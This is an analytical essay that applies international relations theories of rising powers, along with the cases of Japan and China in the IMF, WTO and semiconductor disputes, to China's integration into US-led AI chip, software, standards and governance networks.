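# Rising powers in US-led technology and AI governance networks, and what integration means for China's AI sector

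## What integration means and what theories of rising powers predict

A rising power is a state whose share of the world's economic, technological or military capability is growing quickly. Japan was one in the decades after 1945, China has been one since its market reforms of the late 1970s, and India is one today. All three grew in a world whose main institutions the United States had designed or led: the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the trade rules that the World Trade Organization (WTO) now administers, the alliances in Europe and Asia, and later the internet and the supply chains for computer chips. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about what happens when a rising power encounters such a system. Some expect it to integrate into the system, while others expect a fight over the rules or the creation of a second system alongside the first.

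Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this old dispute a practical question for China. Chinese companies build AI models that compete with American ones, but they get much of what they need to build them through US-led networks. A US-led network is a set of institutions, firms or supply links in which the United States or its companies hold the most central position. Businesses created many of these networks to save money, and governments later realized that they could also use them for foreign policy.

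### Four measures of integration

Integration means a state's entry into a US-led network. Because the word covers several different conditions, it helps to split it into four measures:

- Membership is formal admission to a body, or lawful access to a market or tool.
- Influence is the ability to shape a network's rules or products, for example by leading committees or supplying widely used models.
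- Dependence is the cost a state would bear if others cut its access.
- Substitution is the replacement of a foreign input or institution by a domestic or rival one.

A state can score high on one measure of integration and badly on another. By 2018 China had belonged to the WTO for more than sixteen years, held a permanent seat and a veto on the United Nations Security Council, and sold telecommunications equipment around the world. It was a full member with real influence. Then the US government moved to exclude ZTE, a Chinese equipment maker, from global supply chains. Farrell and Newman (2019) write in *Weaponized Interdependence* that the decision appears to have set off a major rethink in Beijing about reliance on foreign chipmakers. China's WTO membership had not reduced that reliance, and its UN veto did not apply to an American export control, a law that forbids or requires a license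 for the sale of specified goods, software or technology abroad.

In AI, the measures must be applied separately to five layers. Chips are the processors that train and run models, along with the memory beside them. Software includes the programming tools that make the chips usable and the open-source code that developers worldwide share. Models are the trained systems. Some companies sell access to them as a service, while others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Standards are the definitions and test methods that technical committees agree on. Governance forums are the summits, UN bodies and other groups where governments discuss rules for AI.

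A government can cut off access much more easily at some of these layers than at others. It can stop a shipment of chips, for example, but not recall a file that thousands of people have already copied.

### The dissatisfied challenger

Power transition theory, the oldest of the theories at issue, predicts conflict. The American political scientist A. F. K. Organski set it out in the 1950s, and Robert Gilpin published a closely related theory in 1981. Both begin with a leading state, or hegemon, strong enough to organize the international system. *Revising order or challenging the balance of military power* (Cooley, Nexon and Ward, 2019) summarizes the logic they share. The hegemon makes the rules, supplies goods such as security and market access, and grants status. It holds the order together partly by offering those goods and partly by taking them away. Meanwhile, other economies grow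 faster, the order costs more to run, and the hegemon loses relative power.

What happens next depends on whether the rising state is satisfied with the order. If it is, the order survives. If it is revisionist, meaning that it seeks to change the rules or the distribution of benefits, the hegemon has to accommodate it or face growing challenges, which in these theories often end in a general war. The winner of that war then writes the next set of rules.

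The cruder version of the theory holds that rising states are revisionist by nature. A state that caught up with the leader and kept defending the leader's rules would be evidence against it, and Japan came partway to doing this. The more careful version is harder to refute because it would classify such a state as satisfied. Unless researchers measure satisfaction separately from behavior, the theory can explain any outcome after the fact.

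Cooley and his co-authors classify states by their attitude to the distribution of military power and their attitude to the rest of the order, such as its rules, institutions and status. Most scholars instead place states on a single scale from content to discontented, which leaves out what a state is discontented with. In the two-dimensional version, a status-quo state accepts both the distribution of power and the rest of the order. A reformist state wants different rules but can accept the balance of power. A positionalist state wants more power under the existing rules, and a revolutionary state wants to overturn both.

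Their account of how states move from one type to another is useful for AI. A positionalist state may find that others are using the tools of the order to keep it militarily weak, and may conclude that it has to challenge the order too. Export controls on AI chips, which Washington defends largely on military grounds, come close to that situation. If the account is right, the controls could help produce the revisionism that American officials fear. However, *Whose Revisionism, Which International Order* (2023) argues that many typologies of this kind overlook how much the label "revisionist" depends on context and on existing rules. The label is hard to apply to AI governance, which so far has few settled rules to revise.

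### An order that is easy to join

The best-known reply to the power transition view is *The Rise of China and the Future of the West* (2008), by G. John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton. Ikenberry accepts that power transitions recur and that some have ended in war, but he thinks the character of the existing order matters more than the rising power's disposition. He argues that the postwar Western order, unlike its predecessors, is "hard to overturn and easy to join."

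This open-order thesis rests on three features of the order. Its markets are open on nondiscriminatory terms, so a rising state can get rich without conquest or rewriting the rules. A coalition leads it, so a challenger has to outgrow the whole group of wealthy democracies, not just the United States. And its dense rules and institutions protect newcomers as well as incumbents; China, for example, can use the WTO's dispute procedures against protectionism aimed at its exports. Ikenberry also cites nuclear weapons, which make war between great powers unlikely. Earlier challengers used war to overturn orders they disliked.

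He also argues that newcomers can gain influence. Votes in the IMF depend on economic shares, so growing countries should have a larger voice. But by his figures, the United States still held 17 percent of the votes in 2008, down from 30, and action required 85 percent. The other members together held only 83 percent, so the United States could block any action. A country could join and grow for a long time before it could outvote the United States.

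Ikenberry therefore expects China to work inside the order and gain influence there, but on a condition that readers often forget. He wrote that the order would live on "if managed properly", and he urged Washington to strengthen the rules and make the order still easier to join. If China had open access but still built a lasting rival system, and other states moved into it, that would be strong evidence against him. If China built its own system after the United States shut it out, that would not refute the thesis, which assumes that the order stays open. Chinese investment in domestic chips after an American ban is therefore weak evidence of how China would have behaved in an open market.

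Ikenberry restated the case ten years later in *Why the Liberal World Order Will Survive* (2018). He accepts that American hegemony may be declining but argues that openness, rules and multilateralism have deep roots of their own. He writes that China may build rival regional institutions, but that there are "stubborn limits" on what it can do with them. This version separates the order's survival from American hegemony, which makes the argument stronger but less informative about networks that depend on American companies.

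### Joining some parts and not others

Some critics thought the argument rested on a false choice. *The False Promise of Chinese Integration into the Liberal International Order*, a late 2014 essay in The National Interest, points out that the "liberal international order" is a label for many separate regimes, such as those on trade, human rights, maritime law, nuclear weapons and climate. States choose among them, and even North Korea and Syria take part in several, though nobody would say that they uphold the order. China can therefore support the trading rules that made it rich while working against other regimes, from inside or outside, as suits it.

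The essay also points out that a state can work through an institution either to preserve it or to weaken it from within. Institutions need money and political effort to keep running, so a powerful member can also let them decline by withholding both, without announcing a challenge. Of the measures above, influence and substitution might reveal this neglect, but membership would not.

Ikenberry reasonably answers that a state working from inside the system is unlikely to use force to bring it down, and that this matters a good deal. The National Interest partly concedes the point. The mixed strategy still seems plainly right as a description of what states do. But if China may do some of each, nearly any record of Chinese conduct will fit. The account lacks a rule that specifies which mixture to expect where.

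Kastner, Pearson and Rector (2016), in *Invest, Hold Up, or Accept*, focus on China's bargaining position on each issue rather than its supposed character. The first variable is China's outside options, meaning how well it would do if cooperation failed, compared with the established powers. The second is whether the established powers regard China's contribution as indispensable. They expect a rising power with poor outside options to invest in a regime. A rising power with good outside options has less reason to contribute. If the established powers regard its contribution as indispensable, it can hold up the regime by withholding cooperation until it gets better terms. Otherwise, it accepts the existing arrangement and free rides on their efforts.

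The same state can thus behave in three ways at once, and can change its behavior without changing its aims. In *China's Strategic Multilateralism*, Kastner and colleagues (2020) conclude that China went from accepting to investing in Central Asia, from accepting to holding up in global finance, and from holding up to investing in climate negotiations. They conclude that it mostly accepted on nuclear nonproliferation, but invested selectively over North Korea.

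The rule gives fairly specific predictions for AI. Chinese exporters need technical standards that foreign buyers recognize, and a purely Chinese standard is a poor alternative, so the rule predicts that China will invest in the standards committees. An agreement to limit dangerous AI would achieve little without China, one of the two leading producers, so China could hold out for concessions there. Heavy Chinese contributions to a forum that China could easily replace would count against the theory. China partly creates its own outside options, which complicates these predictions. It may invest in the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026 on China's initiative, but WAICO is also an alternative that strengthens China's bargaining position everywhere else.

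### Position in a network

Bargaining theory treats each issue as a separate negotiation, while the political scientist Stacie Goddard studies how the negotiations connect. *Embedded Revisionism* (Goddard 2018) treats institutions as networks, meaning patterns of continuing dealings among states, and argues that a revisionist state's strategy follows from its position in them. That position determines what resources the state can draw on, both material support and arguments that others will accept as legitimate.

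She uses two measures of position. Access is how well a state's ties connect it to the dominant institutions. Brokerage is how far it links groups that otherwise have few ties to each other, so that they have to deal through it. Crossing the two gives four types:

| Type of revisionist | Access | Brokerage | Expected strategy | Goddard's test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | High | Low | Engage through institutions | Russia in the 1820s |
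| Bridging | High | High | Rule-based revolution | Prussia in the 1860s |
| Isolated | Low | High | Exit from the system | Soviet Union in the early Cold War |
| Rogue | Low | Low | Violence against the order | Japan in the 1920s and 1930s |

An integrated revisionist has a lot to lose and no following of its own, so it presses for change through the usual channels. A bridging revisionist can call on supporters in several camps and use the language of the existing rules to justify large changes. An isolated revisionist can withdraw to its own camp. A rogue revisionist has neither access nor followers, so its only remaining option is force.

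The theory assumes that a state wants change and does not address how much. It implies that a revisionist state that loses access keeps its aims but moves down the table. China's AI sector fits several rows at once because it has good access to the international standards committees but restricted access to the best chips. If WAICO brings together governments that have little say in US-led groups, it would add to China's brokerage. The theory suggests that a China with high brokerage would try to rewrite the rules from within if it kept its access, and would build a separate system if it were cut off. The theory would not easily explain a China that lost access and had a large following elsewhere but still put its effort into US-led bodies.

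### Surveillance and chokepoints

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use the term "weaponized interdependence" to describe how a state at the center of a network can use its position to watch other states or cut them off.

Farrell and Newman's argument starts with how networks grow. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, and the ties between them. New nodes are more likely to attach to nodes that already have many ties. A service becomes more valuable as more people use it, and firms at the center learn faster because more information reaches them. Eventually a few hubs carry most of the traffic, and anyone who wants to leave has to persuade many others to leave too. Farrell and Newman find that the major networks became more centralized, whereas earlier liberal scholars, including Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, had expected several competing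 hubs and networks that became less unequal over time.

Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments. European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that a single New York bank was building. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, making it a much bigger hub than the one the banks had wanted to avoid.

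A government with authority over a hub gains two powers. The first is surveillance, since it can read the information that passes through the hub. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe everyone. The second is the chokepoint effect, the power to deny access to a link that many depend on and few control.

To obtain data through a network or cut other states off from it, a government needs legal jurisdiction over the network's hub and suitable domestic institutions, as well as a central position. The two cases in Farrell and Newman's article differ on this. In bank messaging, the United States, acting with its European allies, could both obtain data and cut countries off. On the internet, it collected enormous amounts of data through American companies but had no comparable institutions for ordering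 those companies to exclude other states. American economic and military strength was the same in both cases, so strength alone cannot explain the difference. The evidence is limited to these two cases, which Farrell and Newman present as a test of plausibility rather than proof.

For AI, the theory implies that chips are the layer most exposed to American pressure, because few firms can make the leading ones and the United States has a working system of export licenses. Farrell and Newman note that oil is hard to weaponize because it has many sellers and no single point of control. Open-weight models look more like oil, since copies sit on machines everywhere. Models that companies offer only as an online service are closer to SWIFT, because the provider can observe use and end it.

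The target then responds by isolating itself, turning the network against its owner, or trying to reshape the network to reduce its exposure. Lock-in lasts only while the benefits of staying in the network outweigh the drawbacks, which is why the ZTE decision matters as a warning as well as a display of strength. The theory does not predict which response a state will choose or whether it will work. The theory would be weakened if a cut-off at a highly concentrated layer did not harm the target, or if the target did not look for substitutes.

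Revisionist states can use the same tools. Goddard's chapter in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2020), a volume that Daniel Drezner edited with Farrell and Newman, is subtitled "How Interdependence Gives Revisionists Weapons for Change." China processes most of the world's rare earths, so buyers of rare-earth magnets depend on China much as buyers of chips depend on US-led supply chains.

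### Why newcomers strengthen the hub

If hubs are dangerous, one might expect states to avoid them. Oatley, Winecoff and colleagues (2013), in *The Political Economy of Global Finance*, explain why they mostly do not. Their model has two ingredients. Fitness is whatever makes a node attractive in itself; for a financial center this means sound institutions, good regulation and a reputation for protecting investors. Preferential attachment is the tendency to connect to nodes that already have many connections. In the simplest form of the model, which the physicists Ginestra Bianconi and Albert-László Barabási developed, the two multiply:

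chance that a new tie goes to node *i* = (fitness of *i* × ties of *i*) ÷ (the sum of fitness × ties over all nodes)

Suppose a hub has 72 ties and a fitness of 1, and its only rival has 10 ties and a fitness of 2. If new ties are distributed in proportion to existing ties multiplied by fitness, the hub scores 72 and the rival 20. The hub therefore gets about 78 percent of new ties despite its lower fitness, and each one makes the next more likely. A rising power that forms ties with the hub strengthens it, whether or not it intends to.

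The financial data are consistent with this pattern. Oatley and colleagues took the foreign portfolio investments of 68 countries in 2009 and drew a link wherever one country had placed more than 7.5 percent of its total in another. The United States had links from 72 percent of the countries and Britain from 35 percent, while the median country had none. This was just after a financial crisis that had begun in the United States. During the worst of it, money had flowed into American assets because investors had no comparably suitable alternative, even though many commentators expected the crisis to end American dominance.

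The model allows for change but predicts that it will be sudden. A rival can improve for years with little visible effect because habit and the hub's large user base keep users where they are. The gap between the hub's size and its fitness grows until it passes some threshold, and the network then rearranges itself all at once. Nobody can locate the threshold in advance. This makes the model hard to test, because it predicts a long period without change both for a secure hub and for one about to lose its place. Steady migration to a clearly less fit rival would be better evidence against it.

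Applying the model to AI requires two cautions. First, investors in finance are drawn to markets with many traders because it is easier to sell there. Roughly the same happens in software, where programmers prefer tools that other programmers already know, but the effect is weaker in chips and comes mainly through the software. The second, more serious caution is that investors in the model are free to attach to the hub, whereas an export control prevents a newcomer from doing so. The newcomer's purchases, engineering time and bug reports then go to a rival that would have received little of them in an open market.

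### When the dominant state changes the rules

*Challenging the liberal order* (2021) disputes the picture given so far, in which the United States defends the order. It argues that scholars have treated rising states as challengers and established states as guardians by definition, when they should have compared how these states behave. By that comparison, it argues, China became less revisionist as its power grew, while the United States became more so, especially in Donald Trump's first term. It also argues that the main pressure on the liberal order came from domestic politics in the West.

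Cooley and colleagues show that the idea is at least coherent. A hegemon can be satisfied with the distribution of power and still want different rules, which makes it a reformist in their scheme. They cite the George W. Bush administration, which sought to change parts of the order while preserving American primacy. The claim that China has become less revisionist is more doubtful and depends on which rules one counts. The mixed-strategy critics would say that China has become less revisionist on trade but not on human rights.

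Recent American conduct gives the argument more weight than it had in 2021. Drezner (2026), in *Network and Structural Power*, finds that the United States is still at the center of the world's financial, digital and diplomatic networks. It once tried to bring in as many participants as possible and reassured them by binding itself to rules. In this century it has shifted to an extractive strategy, making larger demands with less allied support. It also coerces more often, with hardly any change in its rate of success. Allies have begun to consider how to rely less on American networks, but Drezner sees the largest threat in China, which can resist American pressure better than anyone else and is building its own networks.

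China's alternatives are mostly still small. Its payment system, CIPS, has 194 direct participants, while SWIFT has more than 11,500 member institutions. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, since other banks can reach CIPS through the direct participants, but the gap is very large by any measure. Drezner also warns against reading too much into size, because networks tend to look irreplaceable until shortly before they are replaced. Russia's gas pipelines to Europe seemed a lasting source of power, but Europe began buying gas elsewhere once the war in Ukraine started. China's hold on critical minerals has so far proved firmer, and Drezner says it is why the Trump administration reversed course in the 2025 trade war.

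### What the theories predict for China's AI sector

Drezner expects AI to make many economies more dependent on American technology. But most of these works are about other subjects and other decades, so the predictions below apply their logic to AI.

| Theory | Prediction for China's AI sector | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Power transition | As China nears American capability, it rejects US-led rules and builds rival bodies, if it is dissatisfied | China draws level, has clear grievances and still defends the existing rules |
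| Open order | Chinese firms and officials stay in US-led networks and gain influence there, as long as access stays open | China builds lasting rivals, and others join them, while access is open |
| Mixed strategy | China supports the layers that serve it and bypasses, alters or neglects the rest | China makes the same choice at every layer |
| Invest, hold up or accept | China invests in bodies it cannot replace, bargains hard where others need it, and free rides elsewhere | China contributes heavily where it has good alternatives |
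| Network position | Lost access plus a following abroad leads to a separate system; continued access plus a following leads to attempts to rewrite the rules | China exits despite good access, or stays engaged after losing it |
| Weaponized interdependence | The United States applies pressure where hubs are few, above all in chips, and China seeks substitutes there first | A cut-off in chips costs China little, or prompts no search for substitutes |
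| Hub attachment | Chinese developers keep using the American hub where they can; rivals gain slowly, then perhaps abruptly | Users who are free to choose move steadily to a less fit rival |
| Revisionist hegemon | American restrictions cause more of the separation than Chinese choices do | China withdraws from networks that the United States has kept open |

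## Earlier rising powers: Japan, and China before the contest over AI

Japan rose twice in the twentieth century. During its first rise it belonged to the main international institutions of the day, but ended up at war with the states that had founded them. After the war it rose again as an American ally. China later joined many of the same institutions as postwar Japan, but without the alliance. Studying both countries therefore tests the theories more fairly than studying China alone.

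### Japan's break with the order in the 1930s

In the 1920s Japan held a permanent seat on the Council of the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War had founded to keep the peace. In 1922 it signed the Washington treaties, which limited the great powers' battleships. In September 1931 Japanese army officers in Manchuria, a region of northeastern China, staged an explosion on a railway and used it as a pretext to seize the region. Japan's foreign ministry accepted a League inquiry that year while the army kept advancing. The League's Assembly adopted the inquiry's findings in February 1933, with only Japan voting against. A month later Japan announced that it would leave the League.

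*The Outsiders* (Goddard 2022) uses Japan's case to argue against the belief that membership in institutions restrains ambitious states. Japan was in good standing in both the League and the Washington system when it invaded. Goddard adds that its leaders turned to force only after failing to expand through those institutions. Her earlier *Embedded Revisionism* classes interwar Japan as a rogue revisionist, a state with few useful ties. The two descriptions are compatible, because Japan's seat on the League Council did not give it partners who would support its demands.

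At the Paris peace conference of 1919, Japan proposed a clause on racial equality for the League of Nations' covenant. Most of the delegates who voted supported it, but Woodrow Wilson, who was in the chair, ruled that it needed unanimity. Hurrell and Loke (2017), in *Emerging Powers and Global Order*, argue that Japan's rise mattered for this claim to equal status as well as for its army and economy. Counting memberships would miss this kind of grievance.

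None of this made war inevitable. Thomas Burkman, a historian of Japan's years in the League, finds diplomats and intellectuals who favored accommodation well into the 1930s, and he sees continuity between their outlook and Japan's cooperative policy after 1945. Power transition theory also doesn't explain the timing well. It predicts conflict when the challenger nears the leader in power, but Japan's economy in 1940 was only about a fifth the size of America's.

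Dependence explains more of the final step. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, which froze Japanese assets in July 1941 and so cut off the supply. Japan's leaders then decided to seize the oil fields of Southeast Asia and attack the American fleet that might stop them. Japan's expansionism predated the embargo, since it had already been fighting a full-scale war in China for four years. Still, a severely dependent state responded to a cut-off with violence, which Farrell and Newman's list of responses (isolation, retaliation and reshaping) does not really cover.

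### Japan inside the American alliance

After its defeat and occupation, Japan signed a security treaty with the United States in 1951. It joined the IMF and the World Bank in 1952, the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), in 1955, and the United Nations in 1956. The World Bank's *Japan* (2026) lists 31 projects in the country worth $863 million. The last was a $100 million expressway loan approved in July 1966. In 1968, Japan had the second-largest economy in the capitalist world.

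By 1995 Japan's economy was about 70 percent the size of America's at market exchange rates, much closer than in 1940, and Japan had not tried to overturn the US-led order. This fits Ikenberry's open-order thesis well, but it also fits the careful version of power transition theory, in which a satisfied state does not fight. We cannot use the case to decide between them, because Japan relied on American troops for its defense and would have lost a great deal by mounting a serious challenge. It may have accepted the order because it was satisfied, because it was dependent, or both.

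### The 1986 semiconductor agreement

Japan's alliance with the United States did not protect its chip makers from American pressure. By 1986 Japanese companies made roughly three quarters of the world's dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the standard working memory of computers, and had just passed American companies in total chip sales. Intel had stopped making DRAM the year before. American producers accused Japanese companies of dumping, or selling abroad below cost or below the home price, and some officials in Washington worried that American weapons would come to depend on Japanese parts.

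The two governments signed an agreement in September 1986. The United States suspended its dumping cases, and in return Japanese companies gave their cost data to the US Commerce Department, which set a minimum price for each company. Japan's government also agreed to monitor the prices of chips sold to other countries, so that cheap Japanese memory would not reach American competitors through Europe or Southeast Asia. It promised to help foreign companies sell chips in Japan, where they had a little under 10 percent of the market. A confidential side letter recorded that the American industry expected this share to exceed 20 percent within five years.

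In April 1987 President Reagan judged that Japan had not kept its agreement with the United States and imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, including computers and television sets. Fujitsu had dropped its plan to buy Fairchild, a founding company of Silicon Valley, after American officials objected. Fairchild already belonged to a foreign-controlled company, Schlumberger, so the officials cannot have been objecting to foreign ownership as such.

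The agreement had some odd results:

- Japanese chip makers at first earned more. Their government pressed them to cut output, memory prices rose sharply in 1988, and they collected the higher price.
- Few American companies were left in DRAM to benefit. Texas Instruments and Micron did, while American computer makers paid more for parts.
- Samsung of South Korea, which the agreement did not bind, could expand behind the higher prices. It became the largest DRAM maker in the early 1990s.
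- The foreign share of Japan's chip market passed 20 percent at the end of 1992, under a second agreement that stated the target openly.

American companies regained the lead in world chip sales in 1993, and Japan's share fell from about half in 1988 to about a tenth in 2019. Most of this change had causes other than the agreement. The yen had risen steeply since 1985, and Japanese companies had concentrated on memory chips shortly before profits on them shrank. Korean companies invested heavily in memory, and the personal computer made Intel's processors more valuable than memory chips.

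The episode shows that an ally with no wish to overturn the existing order could still face restrictions once it led in a technology that Washington considered strategic. It also supports the argument that the leading state can be the one that revises the rules. Japan had adopted the price monitoring at American insistence, and after the European Community complained, a GATT panel found in 1988 that part of it broke the trade rules.

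The parallel with China's AI sector is limited. The United States wanted Japan to charge more for its chips and buy more American ones, but it did not try to keep advanced chips out of Japan.

### Why some institutions adjust to a rising member

During the same decade, Japan was asking for more say in the IMF and the World Bank. Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* describes a campaign for more votes, more Japanese staff and more respect for Japan's ideas about development. Japanese officials threatened to withhold money if they did not get their way. They reached their goals much faster in the World Bank than in the IMF.

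Lipscy's earlier article, *Explaining Institutional Change*, points out that the two institutions have the same members and the same internal rules, so differences in membership or rules can't explain why they diverged. He attributes the divergence to the work each does. Individual governments, regional banks and charities can all give development aid, so a dissatisfied member of the World Bank can take its money elsewhere, and the Bank has to accommodate it or lose relevance.

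A financial crisis is harder to fight alone, because doing so takes surveillance of the world's finances, a lot of money at short notice, and an outside body that can take the blame for imposing harsh conditions. Dissatisfied IMF members have no alternative, so the IMF can change slowly without losing them.

Japan had its own large aid program and a leading role in the Asian Development Bank, whose presidents have all been Japanese. It was also paying almost 19 percent of the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, according to *Global Cheapskates*, a 1986 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, yet its share in the Bank was only a fraction of a percentage point above West Germany's. Japan therefore had contributions it could withhold. When it proposed an Asian Monetary Fund in 1997, during the Asian financial crisis, the United States and the IMF opposed the plan, China did not support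 it, and it failed within months.

A threat to leave still does not guarantee reform. Lipscy recounts that the United States quit UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in 1984 after failing to win more influence for the largest contributors. UNESCO did not seriously reform until 1999.

More votes did not give Japan an equal voice in the World Bank's thinking, either. Japan persuaded the Bank to study why East Asia had grown rich, hoping that the Bank would come to see more merit in a strong role for government. Wade argues in *Japan, the World Bank, and the Art of Paradigm Maintenance* that in the resulting study, *The East Asian Miracle* (1993), the Bank gave some ground but largely preserved its free-market outlook. Japan also lagged in staffing. By Lipscy's figures for 2012, it had 49 high-ranking officers in international organizations, while Australia, with a far smaller population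 and economy, had 101.

### China joined

People often conflate three claims about China: that it joined the order, that it complied with the rules, and that joining changed its aims. The first is true. Goddard notes that China was slow to enter international organizations after it opened its economy in 1979 but belonged to more than 50 by 2000. It joined the WTO in December 2001, after fifteen years of negotiation.

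American officials hoped for political change in China as well as trade. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright spoke of a "liberalizing effect" on politics and human rights there, though she warned that progress would be gradual at best. Goddard points out that the policy was also meant to give China more to lose if it broke the rules, since trade would make it rich and institutions would give it status.

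In September 2005 Robert Zoellick, then deputy secretary of state, gave the policy its best-known name when he said that the United States should now urge China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the system. This was a request, though the speech is sometimes remembered as praise for what China had become. Zoellick treated China's membership as settled and asked it to help maintain the system that had made it rich, for example by acting against intellectual property theft and pressing North Korea and Iran over their nuclear programs. He did not assume that membership alone would lead China to do these things.

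### What China's compliance record measures

In its first twenty years in the WTO, China faced 47 complaints over 34 separate matters. By the end of that period, 27 of the matters had closed, 15 through a settlement and 12 after China carried out the ruling against it. Six were still in litigation and one had lapsed.

The auto parts case is typical of the better outcomes. China charged 25 percent on parts that arrived as kits for a complete vehicle, instead of its normal 10 percent tariff on parts. The European Union, the United States and Canada complained and won. *China's Response to WTO Complaints Filed Against It* (Lester and Zhu, 2018) reports that the WTO adopted the ruling in January 2009 and that China repealed the charge by the end of August.

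By then the charge had been in force for more than four years. WTO remedies normally apply only to the future, so nobody got the money back, and a government can obey every ruling and still gain from the years its measure was in force. A government may also comply on paper but keep a similar policy under another name. This is one reason CSIS's *How Influential is China in the World Trade Organization?* calls the record mixed. The dispute figures have also become less informative because the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body until it stopped working in December 2019. A government that loses a case can now leave it unresolved by appealing to a body with no members.

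The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates American trade deals, accuses China of "violating, disregarding and evading" the rules. But in one report, summarized by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it attributes the "vast majority" of the harm to China's state-led economic model and not to its occasional breaches. In a 2025 statement, USTR repeated that after 23 years in the WTO, China still ran a state-directed economy, contrary to the organization's norms. If that is right, China could comply almost perfectly and still disappoint the people who let it in, because they expected the rules to change an economic model that the rules mostly do not forbid.

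### Votes in the IMF and a new bank in Beijing

China's influence in the financial institutions grew much more slowly than its economy. IMF members agreed in December 2010 to shift votes toward the faster-growing economies. Key parts of the package needed approval from members holding 85 percent of the votes, so the changes could not take effect without the United States (Congressional Research Service, *IMF Reforms*, 2014). Congress did not approve them until the end of 2015, and the key amendment took effect in January 2016 (IMF, *Historic Quota and Governance Reforms Become Effective*, 2016).

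The reform raised China's share of the votes from just under 4 percent to about 6 percent. The IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017) lists China at 6.09 percent that April, Japan at 6.16 and the United States at 16.53. The order of these three countries has not changed since, although China's economy is now several times the size of Japan's.

Votes at the IMF follow quotas, the sums that members pay in, and the IMF has a formula for what quotas ought to be. In *A Challenging Imperative*, Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques calculate what would happen if members applied the formula in full. China's share of the votes would rise from 6.08 to 13.84 percent, while the United States' share would fall to 13.99 percent and it would lose its veto. They call that outcome a non-starter in current negotiations.

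Later events support them. In 2023 members agreed on the next increase, which raises all quotas by half and leaves shares nearly unchanged. Even so, Congress left it out of a spending bill in March 2026, as David Lawder reported. According to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still seeking approval in October 2026 and wanted any later shift in shares to wait for a new formula. The IMF's (2026) principles, published in April, call for gradual reform and no "excessive change" in any member's share at a single review.

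Lipscy's theory predicts this slowness, but it also predicts that the World Bank would do clearly better, and whether it did is less certain. The Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank shareholding review* (2025) reports that a 2010 review raised China's vote in the Bank's main lending arm from 2.77 to 4.42 percent, making China the third-largest shareholder. A capital increase agreed in 2018 raised its vote to nearly 6 percent. The Bank did not have to wait five years for Congress, but China ended up with about the same share in both institutions.

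The theory better predicts where China would build its own institutions. In 2013 Xi Jinping proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which opened in Beijing in January 2016 with $100 billion in capital. The Obama administration discouraged its allies from joining. Britain, Germany, France, Australia and South Korea joined anyway, while Japan and the United States stayed out. China holds about 26 percent of the votes, and the most important decisions need 75 percent, so China can veto them, as the United States can in the IMF.

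New institutions are easiest to start in development lending. China and its partners did much less in crisis finance. The emergency fund that China set up with Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa as an alternative to the IMF lets a member draw only 30 percent of its allotment unless the member also has an IMF program.

Hurrell and Loke call such bodies "exit options" and see rising powers using them while also demanding more say in the old institutions. Whether the AIIB counts against Ikenberry's argument depends on how open the old institutions were. China built the bank while Congress was holding up the IMF reform, but the AIIB does the same kind of work as the World Bank, which had already given China more votes. The AIIB therefore looks more like a hedge than a response to exclusion. It has operated fairly conventionally, and it made many of its early loans jointly with the World Bank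 and the Asian Development Bank.

### Whether membership changed China's aims

The legal scholars Gregory Shaffer and Henry Gao describe how joining the WTO changed parts of the Chinese government, universities, law firms and businesses, which had to learn to operate under binding international dispute settlement. But China may have kept the same goals and used its new expertise in trade law to pursue them more effectively. Its commerce ministry now publishes its own yearly report on American violations of WTO rules. In the 2025 edition, the ministry accuses Washington of trade bullying and double standards on industrial policy (MOFCOM, 2025).

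Goddard argues in *The Outsiders* that membership in the order's institutions failed to restrain China and Russia and helped them to challenge it, because institutions give a state allies, leverage over its trading partners and legitimacy for its views. Her model is Prussia, which unified Germany between 1864 and 1871 while remaining a core member of Europe's institutions. A revisionist state of this kind at first looks like a reformer and changes one rule at a time. She thinks China is well placed to do the same, since it has strong positions both inside and outside the US-led order.

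Goddard recommends keeping rivals inside institutions, with the modest goal of making competition more predictable. She does not conclude that admitting China was a mistake, though the political scientist John Mearsheimer has called it possibly the worst strategic blunder any country has made in recent history. She answers that institutions still affect how a state pursues its aims, and that China has had little need for force because it has other means.

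The argument is stronger for China than for Russia. Goddard says that membership helped both, but she also describes Russia as a bit player in the institutions and says it turned to violence because it had few other resources. If so, membership gave Russia rather little. Access to foreign markets plainly helped China grow, but the argument is still hard to test because nobody knows what China would have wanted or done outside the WTO.

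Ikenberry had answered part of this four years earlier, in *Why the Liberal World Order Will Survive*. He distinguishes struggles over territory, over the values written into the rules, and over who holds authority in existing institutions. A campaign for more IMF votes is a struggle over authority, and a state that wants a larger share of an institution usually wants the institution to survive. He also argues that China's export-led model works best when other countries stay open, so a closed Chinese bloc would hurt China. The other large rising powers are mostly democracies that have little desire to join such a bloc.

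This argument is persuasive about trade and finance, where China gains from the rules, but weaker on values, where Ikenberry himself finds the sharpest disagreement. It also does not fully answer Goddard, because a state can sincerely want an institution to survive and still change its purpose. Goddard's warning is also weak, because if a patient revisionist looks just like a reformer for decades, China's cooperative record can never count as evidence against it. China's Belt and Road Initiative, a program of infrastructure projects abroad, is the sort of case on which the two views differ. Chinese officials first presented it as a complement to the existing economic order, but Goddard notes that they later began to describe it as a step toward a different one.

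## Technical standards: China in the ISO and IEC committees on AI

A country can advance more easily in the committees that write technical standards than in the IMF. It gains committee posts largely by sending capable people and paying for their time, whereas China's share of IMF votes can hardly change without the consent of the US Congress. China has also kept its access to these committees throughout its dispute with the United States over AI, so they are a better test of how China behaves in an open network than the market for advanced chips is.

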